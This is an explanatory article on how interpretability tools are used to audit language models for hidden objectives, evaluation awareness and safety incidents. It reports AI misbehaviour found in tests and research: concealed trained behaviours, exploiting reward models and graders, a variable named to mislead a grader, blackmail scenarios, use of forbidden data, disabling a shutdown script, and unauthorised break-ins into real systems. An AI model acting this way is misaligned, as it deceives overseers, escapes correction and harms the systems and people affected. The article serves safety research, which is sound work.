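Steering and detection both start from a concept someone has already named, but an auditor first has to find out what is wrong with a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test auditing. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. The training used either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. The researchers then trained each model not to confess to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

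An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour. With an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another language model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the audited model continued them without the usual chat format. The two next-best tools also used a second model to write varied prompts, and reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with the chat interface, and it often didn't use the tool at all.

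Tools that used the model's internals gave mixed results. With the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered success by about 4 percentage points on both kinds of model. Steering the model towards honesty had the lowest success rate of any tool, 22.3% overall, because it often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have, and the agent followed them up.

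The best black-box tool's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. It found 87% of the behaviours in models that had learned them from documents and received the weaker training, perhaps because these models could reproduce parts of those documents. On models that had learned the behaviours from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on the chat interface by more than 2.1 points.

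A tool can find the right evidence and still not help the agent using it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent investigating the model then asked general questions about code and puzzles. A more capable agent might have made better use of this clue. The autoencoder tool also examined activations from only 50 general prompts, so it could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in particular situations.

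When internal tools helped, other tools usually could too. In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with the chat interface, eight with autoencoder features, and 14 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The best black-box tool succeeded in 15 runs.

Activation oracles may also reveal less than they seem to. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that they often gave vague answers and made up details when asked for specifics. Many of their apparent successes could have come from inferring the nearby text and paraphrasing it. If so, an auditor could get the same information by reading the text. Natural language autoencoders, a newer way of turning activations into text, have done better in one audit, covered in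 the next section.

All these audits used planted behaviours. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), interpretability results on models with planted behaviours depend strongly on how researchers trained the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that a tool's benefit on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### When a model's explanations are false

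Black-box methods are vulnerable to models that give misleading accounts of themselves. *Pando* (2026) tests this with models trained to make decisions by known rules. Some of the models explain their decisions truthfully, some falsely and some not at all. An agent sees a model's responses to ten questions, sometimes along with the results of an internal method, and has to predict the model's decisions in new cases.

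Prompting did at least as well as every internal method when the explanations were truthful, but when they were missing or false, the agent did better with gradient-based attribution, which measures how strongly each part of the input affects the output. An internal method can therefore seem useless in tests on models that give truthful explanations and still help with a model that gives misleading ones. Researchers can also overrate an internal method by crediting it with information they could have got by asking the model a few more questions.

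### Searching without labels

The main objection to the negative results is that they come from testing autoencoders on the wrong task. Probes and steering vectors need examples of a concept, so someone has to think of the concept first. An autoencoder learns its features without labels, so it might reveal a concept nobody had thought to look for.

In Smith and colleagues' experiment, one of the autoencoder features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The team then realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions, and removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. The autoencoder therefore contributed to the excellent results of the linear probe that outperformed it. However, Kantamneni and colleagues showed that a similar flaw could be found without an autoencoder. In a dataset for telling AI-written text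 from human text, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They first noticed this through an autoencoder feature, but they could also detect it by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and checking which tokens scored highest.

The lack of labels matters less for concepts that are easy to describe, because examples can be generated for very little money. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, 144 examples cost less than a cent. It matters more for deception, because a model instructed to lie may not lie. But using an autoencoder as a detector usually requires labels too, to choose the right features, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders had no advantage on average when labels were scarce.

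Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of finding unknown, systematic differences between models' replies. They gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In the first method, a language model described the differences in each pair of replies, and the method grouped and summarised these descriptions. In the second, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder read all the replies, and the method picked out the features that were active more often on one model's replies than on the other's.

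The differences the two methods found held up about equally well on new prompts. Both methods detected that the newer of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. The language model reported this directly, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that draw a table. Only the language model detected that fine-tuning another model on risky financial advice had cut its average reply from 496 tokens to 68. The autoencoder method was better at detecting small details of wording and format.

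Neither method read the internals of the models being compared, so this comparison does not show that doing so is unnecessary. The autoencoder analysed the activations of a separate model that read their replies. In a third test, one model had learned to assume its user was a woman. Both methods missed this, and a later check found that the assumption never appeared openly in the replies. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's activations could plausibly have revealed it.

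## What have they found in the safety testing of real models?

Researchers using these methods have found that models often recognise a test without mentioning it, and that suppressing this recognition can make a model behave worse. The methods have also helped researchers trace a few strange behaviours to their causes. Almost all the published evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and outsiders have been able to check very little of it.

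### A hidden objective planted on purpose

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model with a known fault to see which investigators would find it. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, which score an AI system's replies during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal its reasons. It exploited the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models rather than 47 separate behaviours.

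Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Two could use sparse autoencoders and quickly found features related to reward-model bias. A third had no autoencoders but had the training data and could control the model's input freely. It found the objective by starting the model's reply with what looked like private notes about what not to mention, then letting the model continue. The fourth could only send the model ordinary messages and did not find the objective.

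This is weak evidence that auditors need a model's internals, because the third team succeeded without autoencoders and the fourth lacked the training data as well as the internals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which AI agents played the same game. The agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have helped partly by letting the agents search the training data.

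Real misalignment could also be harder to find. These documents spelled out the objective, but if a model picked one up from many weak influences, there might be no such document to find. AuditBench, described earlier, covers more kinds of behaviour, but its developers planted those faults too.

### Suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests

With a production model, nobody knows the right answer in advance. The model may also behave better than it would in ordinary use if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

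Anthropic looked in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for evidence that the model recognised tests. Features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training, and they activated on emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail, according to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article on the news site Transformer. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed such features by steering. According to a forum post by the researcher Tim Hua, they also steered with vectors built from contrasting prompts, such as one that presents a scenario as fiction and one that presents it as real.

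Measured misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. The system card, Anthropic's report on the model's testing, gives an example in which the model had to train a content filter under competitive pressure. Normally it refused to use 4.1 million user records marked "do not use". With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the records and wrote that doing so broke the company's policy.

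The model's perfect score therefore depended partly on the representations that Anthropic suppressed. But we can't conclude that the model would misbehave 8% of the time in ordinary use, because the scenarios were artificial and steering puts a model in an unusual state. A feature for suspicious content might also help the model notice fraud or dishonest requests, so suppressing it could make the model less careful in general. The sycophancy steering vector in the earlier example had a similar side effect when it switched off a safety warning.

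Anthropic also suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles, without the model trying to look good. The experiments don't show whether recognising the test restrains the model or whether writing about it does.

A second experiment tested how much these features matter when nobody steers the model. Anthropic sampled ten replies from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 to each of 100 prompts that tempted it to misbehave. Among replies that did not mention a test, the features predicted misaligned behaviour weakly, though better than chance. So although steering the features can change the model's behaviour, they explain only a small part of why the unsteered model behaves well on some occasions and badly on others.

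In response to these findings, Anthropic called for more realistic evaluations and recommended that developers make white-box audits a standard part of testing before release. It still judged Sonnet 4.5 to be very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released, partly because the steered versions behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card reports that Anthropic repeated the steering test on that model. Outsiders cannot repeat either test without Anthropic's help, because the company does not release the weights. Hua and colleagues have instead trained their own models to act differently during evaluations, which lets researchers check whether steering restores the behaviour they know the models would otherwise show.

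### Translating activations into text

Steering requires a direction that researchers have already found. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words, so nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from three copies of the same language model:

1. The original model processes a text, and the researchers save its activation $h$ at one token, usually in a middle or late layer.
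2. A second copy, the verbalizer, receives $h$ in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and tries to produce $h$ again.

Training minimises the average error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning that rewards descriptions with smaller errors.

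An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first train both copies on short summaries of texts, which they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write as if describing what a language model would be thinking about. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Some of what reads like a model's thoughts could instead reflect how Opus 4.5 described such thoughts in its summaries.

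The usual score is the share of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The training on summaries brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and the full method reached 0.6–0.8, so the descriptions still miss at least a fifth of the variance.

A high score would mean little if the two copies had developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

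### Suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 did not mention

Anthropic used the method in its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One test checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, the model declined and did not mention being tested, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

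To measure how often this happened, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the description of at least one token referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, in which the model never voiced suspicion. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% on ordinary conversations with users. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

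The comparison with ordinary conversations is essential because a single false alarm is enough to mark a transcript as aware. If each of a transcript's 50 descriptions had an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly mentioning an evaluation, $1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%$ of transcripts would contain a false alarm. The low rate on ordinary conversations shows that false alarms were much rarer than that, at least on this kind of text.

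Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. On six evaluations, the measured rate rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in each.

These checks support comparisons between tests, but the percentages depend on arbitrary choices. On the blackmail test, the measure detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because the randomly sampled tokens often fell outside the relevant passage. Some descriptions for coding problems only identified the SWE-bench format, and recognising a benchmark is different from suspecting a safety test.

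### From a description to a cause

Sometimes the descriptions led to a cause that researchers could confirm by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Descriptions of the activations named the language well before the reply began, as though the model had identified it as the user's native language. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. This is the strongest of the cases because anyone with access to the data can inspect the faulty examples without trusting the autoencoder.

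In another test, the model had to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code execution tool. The right answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

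A third case came from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was instructed not to use macros in a piece of code, but it used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which was never mentioned in the model's written output.

### Invented details and modest audit scores

The verbalizer often invents details. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Researchers can catch such errors by reading the text, but they have no similar way to check a claim about the model's reasoning. The verbalizer might also infer something from the activation that the original model never inferred. False claims remained common throughout training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several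 tokens were also more reliable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method in the auditing game, using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. Without access to the training data, the agent identified the hidden objective in 12–15% of runs with a natural language autoencoder, and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Ordinary sparse autoencoders, this time trained on generic data, did not reliably help.

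The result has several limitations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The researchers had changed the marking scheme to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they found the old scheme too strict. When an agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents, it did well by searching for terms such as "reward model", and the autoencoder did not improve its results.

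The method also takes a lot of compute. Training it on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and reading every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anthropic has released its code and versions for several open models, which anyone can try on the website Neuronpedia (2026). Outsiders can use these to test the method, but they cannot check the results it produced in Claude.

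### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is much cheaper to use and produces a ranked list of words. Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer $\ell$, researchers calculate the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The derivative describes how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would affect the final layer at the same or a later token $t'$. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. To read an activation, they calculate

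$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns final activations into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. An older method, the logit lens, omits $J_\ell$ and treats every layer as if it were the last.

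The average may not hold for a particular prompt. If a small push along some direction raises the score for "fake" by 3 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average effect is $+1$. The lens therefore associates the direction with "fake" even on prompts where the push makes the word less likely.

If we number a model's layers from 0 to 100, the lens works from about layer 38 to layer 92. In earlier layers its output is mostly noise, and in later layers it mainly shows the next word. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the part of the activations it describes never accounts for more than 10% of their variance.

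In the blackmail test, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared while Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the prompt. The researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens and ran each of six versions of the test 30 times. The share of replies that openly mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This agrees with the earlier steering results on the same model, although the directions came from a different method. The experiment has a similar weakness, because the tokens included "sham" and "fals", and removing their directions could also have made the model worse at noticing dishonesty within the scenario. In the other 167 runs, the model usually reasoned that blackmail would be wrong whatever the circumstances.

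The lens can also change how researchers interpret an apparent deception. In one audit, Opus 4.5 was given invented search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. It left them out of its answer and reported other results that it had made up. While the model was reading the invented results, the lens's top words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, which is outside text meant to manipulate it. This makes it less likely that it left them out to hide bad news about Anthropic.

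Individual words are easy to overinterpret. When Opus 4.6 silently corrected a faulty tool in tests, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned its wrong answer. The researchers attribute this to the instructions, which described the tool's output as private. In another test, "panic" appeared as the model, having failed to find a software bug, decided to invent one. The word fits the behaviour well, but this does not establish that anything like panic caused the decision.

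The lens also detected the planted objective in the model from the auditing game. It showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies, even to unrelated questions such as a multiplication problem. It never showed them in a version without the hidden objective, and the logit lens found neither word. But the researchers already knew which two words to count, while an auditor would have had to pick them out of a long list of ordinary ones.

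Outside researchers have tried the lens on open models, with mixed results. In one comparison on two GPT-2 models, it did worse than the logit lens at 33 of 34 layers. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that groups similar activations and gives less weight to groups that produce noisy results.

### Investigating real incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

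Investigators wanted to know whether the models believed they were in a simulation. In one incident, Mythos 5 worked out that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar pressed Anthropic for evidence beyond the transcripts. The office complained that the company had not shared the results of its follow-up experiments, and that nobody outside could check Anthropic's assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the attacks.

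Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 used other evidence as well. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company generated new continuations of the transcripts, tested the models outside the original context and analysed their activations. Activations might reveal that a model represented its environment as real while its written reasoning called it a simulation. Activations that represented a simulation would be harder to interpret, because the instructions had mentioned one and the idea could be present whether or not the model believed it.

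Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internals indicate that it is aware these actions are transgressive. If so, better instructions about what is forbidden might not be enough to prevent them.

Transcripts, rather than activations, revealed a fourth break-in. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed the batch that recorded this incident, which it found while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. SecurityWeek reported that an early version of Opus 4.6 carried out the break-in in January 2026. According to Anthropic, its agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to further transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

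After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its report on Claude Fable 5.1. The break-ins alone could explain the increase, so it is not evidence that the analysis of activations affected the decision.

### Evaluation awareness in the latest models

Anthropic now reports on evaluation awareness regularly. According to Claude Sonnet 5's system card, the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but Anthropic has seen only modest effects on its behaviour. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic examined training episodes on coding tasks where the model was at high risk of learning to exploit the grader. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that summarised the results, reports signs of unspoken awareness of being graded in about 24% of these episodes and active exploitation in 6%. This awareness led the model to present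 its work differently, for example with added caveats, but did not affect the code itself.

An outside review of these reports does not necessarily involve testing the models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines how transparent and verifiable the system card is, and did not set out to evaluate the models directly.

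### Probes as monitors

A more routine use of probes is to monitor for dangerous requests while people use a model, which takes little compute. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, described in early 2025, were separate models, not probes, that read Claude's inputs and outputs. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

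*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) presents a less compute-intensive system that combines linear probes with separate classifiers. The first stage checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more compute. If the first check uses 1 unit of compute and the second uses 100, and 2% of exchanges reach the second, the average is $1 + 0.02 \times 100 = 3$ units per exchange instead of 100. Anthropic's system used one fortieth as much compute as the classifier it was compared with and refused 0.05% of real traffic, or about 500 exchanges in a million. The refusal rate does not measure how many dangerous requests get through, so to test that, people spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system.

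Google has put probes into Gemini, its main family of models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing probes handled short prompts well but often failed on long ones, so the team designed new kinds and trained them on more varied data. Combining a probe with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy for the computing power used. Google used these findings when it deployed its probes, so this research on internals clearly influenced a decision. Most of the evidence on how well the probes work still comes from Google.

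### Little use for model editing

Model editing has contributed almost nothing to these investigations. None of the audits relied on rewriting a fact in the weights, because auditors usually want to know what a model does before anyone changes it. For a developer who wants to remove a harmful tendency, there is also the risk that an edit will change only the model's answers to certain prompts.

Anthropic used ordinary fine-tuning to make a model more honest, then checked the effect with the Jacobian lens. It trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty and other principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. After this training, the model's average dishonesty score on uninterrupted tasks in which an agent had faked a software bug fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection from the trained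 model raised the score to 0.22, while removing them from the original model made no difference.

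## Should AI safety rely on understanding a model's internals?

Evidence from a model's internals can help with AI safety, but it is not yet reliable enough to use alone. It has helped explain some strange behaviour in real models but has not reliably exposed hidden objectives. Researchers disagree about whether much better methods are possible, whether they could arrive in time, and what to work on in the meantime.

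### Explaining a complex system by its parts

Dan Hendrycks, one of the founders of representation engineering, thinks that tracing circuits is the wrong way to study large models. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare a neural network to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking every molecule. They argue that a network's behaviour also comes from many weak interactions, so they would start with patterns across many neurons and work down from there.

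Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a short explanation must leave too much out. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but an explanation a person can grasp might be only a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. They expect short explanations to omit unusual cases in particular, which is where many of the risks are.

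This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model, but a weaker one against explaining a single behaviour. Anthropic only had to find the faulty training examples to learn why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Working from whole representations does not avoid the problem, because a steering vector is also a compressed description. On several datasets, steering vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

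Hendrycks and Hiscott's other main evidence is the field's record, whose returns they call "roughly nonexistent". One example is a 2023 circuit study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, which took months of intensive work and identified components that performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Another example, saliency maps, is less relevant, because Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish the study of circuits from those maps. The essay also predates Anthropic's audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which produced useful results, but mostly by steering or describing activations rather than tracing circuits. This partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference.

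### A scan before AI becomes very powerful

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that developers need to look inside models because a deceptive model would hide its deception from anyone who only observed its behaviour. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) proposes a "brain scan" that would be very likely to detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, change its training and scan it again, as a doctor might use MRI scans before and after treatment.

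In April 2025, Amodei was willing to bet strongly that such a scan would exist within 5–10 years, but he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore called for more interpretability research and for controls on chip exports to China. If the controls gave democracies a lead of one or two years, those countries could use part of it to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

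The main difficulty is that the scan may come too late. On Amodei's dates, it would arrive between 2030 and 2035, so a two-year lead might not be enough. Anthropic also set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, but published results are well short of that. In the auditing game described earlier, agents without the training data seldom found the hidden objective, even with a natural language autoencoder.

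Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a medical MRI shows which brain areas are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron, so the comparison supports their own approach. Amodei could accept this and still want the scan, because a scan only has to detect faults, not fully explain them.

### One layer among several

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, does not expect any method to detect deception reliably, whether it uses a model's internals or only its outputs. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* (2025), he says he sees no realistic way to understand enough of a model to give robust guarantees. According to his interviewer, Wiblin, Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". He still values interpretability as one layer of protection among several.

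How much an internal check adds to behavioural tests depends on which deceptive models it catches. Suppose behavioural tests miss 40% of deceptive models and an internal check misses 70%. If the two methods fail independently, both miss only $0.4 \times 0.7 = 28\%$. But if every deceptive model that passes the behavioural tests also passes the internal check, the combination still misses 40%. Even a weak detector can be useful if it catches models that other tests miss. Researchers can use models with planted faults to measure how much the misses overlap, but the result may not apply to models that become deceptive in other ways.

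### The pragmatic vision

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging research, whatever its method, by how much it improves performance on "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on current models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. Examples include discovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

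The team adopted this standard partly because of its own work on sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but in hindsight it could not say what a given improvement meant, or how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. It learned more from practical tests, such as the comparison with linear probes on harmful requests. It concluded that autoencoders are useful for discovering unexpected things, but that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it.

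Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and learned that it would be shut down before finishing them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers found the cause without examining any activations. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

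Their leading example of useful interpretability is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its evaluation awareness. They take the resulting rise in misalignment to mean that the original tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the steered features were only weak predictors of misbehaviour in the unsteered model.

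A common objection is that this approach would miss major discoveries. One commenter on the post points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, let alone justified them by results expected within ten years. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and want part of the field to continue it. But they think researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical. They suggest that researchers set a time limit on open-ended exploration, often two weeks, and then decide whether to continue.

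*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects instead that internal methods have drawbacks that black-box methods avoid. If researchers judge both by the same practical tests, the paper argues, they will keep work because it scores well rather than because it improves understanding. This is a real risk when the tests are narrow, but a proxy task can also test understanding directly, as the hidden-goal and prompt-prediction tasks do.

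### The ambitious vision

In the same month, Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse-weight models, defended the aim of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), written in a personal capacity. Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information and the overall picture can be misleading, whereas a debugger shows what the program is doing and can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that knowing why a safety method works helps researchers judge whether it will keep working on future models, which may be very different from current ones.

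Gao defines progress as finding explanations that pass stricter tests. To test an explanation of when a feature is active, researchers use it to predict the feature's activations, then replace the real values in the model with these predictions. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a circuit. Researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, and again check whether performance drops.

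Every existing method scores zero on the strongest versions of such tests. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has room to improve and is in no danger of running out of tests. But researchers cannot use these versions to tell which method is better, so for now they have to rely on weaker tests to make progress.

Gao's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become simpler. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, whereas half a dozen channels and neurons can explain similarly complex behaviours in the sparse-weight models. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI built those models to be easier to interpret. The next goal is an equally interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, which might reveal patterns that help with larger models.

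The most serious objection in the comments on Gao's post is that no person could keep all the details of a large model in mind. A researcher who wanted to answer even one question with certainty would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The backup heads in GPT-2, which take over when researchers switch off the name mover heads, show how difficult that is. Researchers could settle for strong evidence instead of certainty, but then their aim would be much closer to the pragmatic one.

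The two programmes also overlap in practice. Nanda and colleagues would welcome a complicated method that beat simple ones on an important task, and Gao wants measurable results. They disagree mainly about how long to support research that has no practical use yet. How long is reasonable depends partly on when very powerful AI arrives. If it arrives within two years, an interpretable GPT-1 would probably not help much. If it takes 15 years, knowledge that applies to many kinds of network could be worth more than tools fitted to current models.

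The answer also depends on how orderly networks are. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that they are much easier to read than most researchers believed. His preliminary estimate, reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026), is that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Some people outside the field called this a historic result, while several interpretability researchers, including Gao, were less excited. Mowshowitz considers it important but says it does not mean interpretability is about to be solved. Even if the estimate is right, knowing each neuron's main job would not explain how thousands of neurons combine to produce a decision.

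### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic has since moved closer to the pragmatic position. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into components. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its practical priorities are to detect misalignment that is not stated in models' written output and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

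One reason is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

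If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, a reliable method for reading activations becomes more valuable. Existing methods would be no more reliable, though, and they may become harder to check, because researchers often test a description of an activation by comparing it with what the model later writes. If the model writes less, they will have fewer such comparisons.

Lindsey's other main reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate, including the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of the situation influenced it. Current methods are better suited to these questions than to a general search for danger, because investigators already know what the model did and can test specific explanations.

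### What it means to find nothing

A general search has to support a claim of absence, such as that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has a dangerous mechanism. Let $c$ be the share of the model that researchers examine, and $d$ the probability that they recognise the mechanism if it lies in that share. If the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere and the search never raises a false alarm, then

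$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-cd)}{1-pcd}.$$

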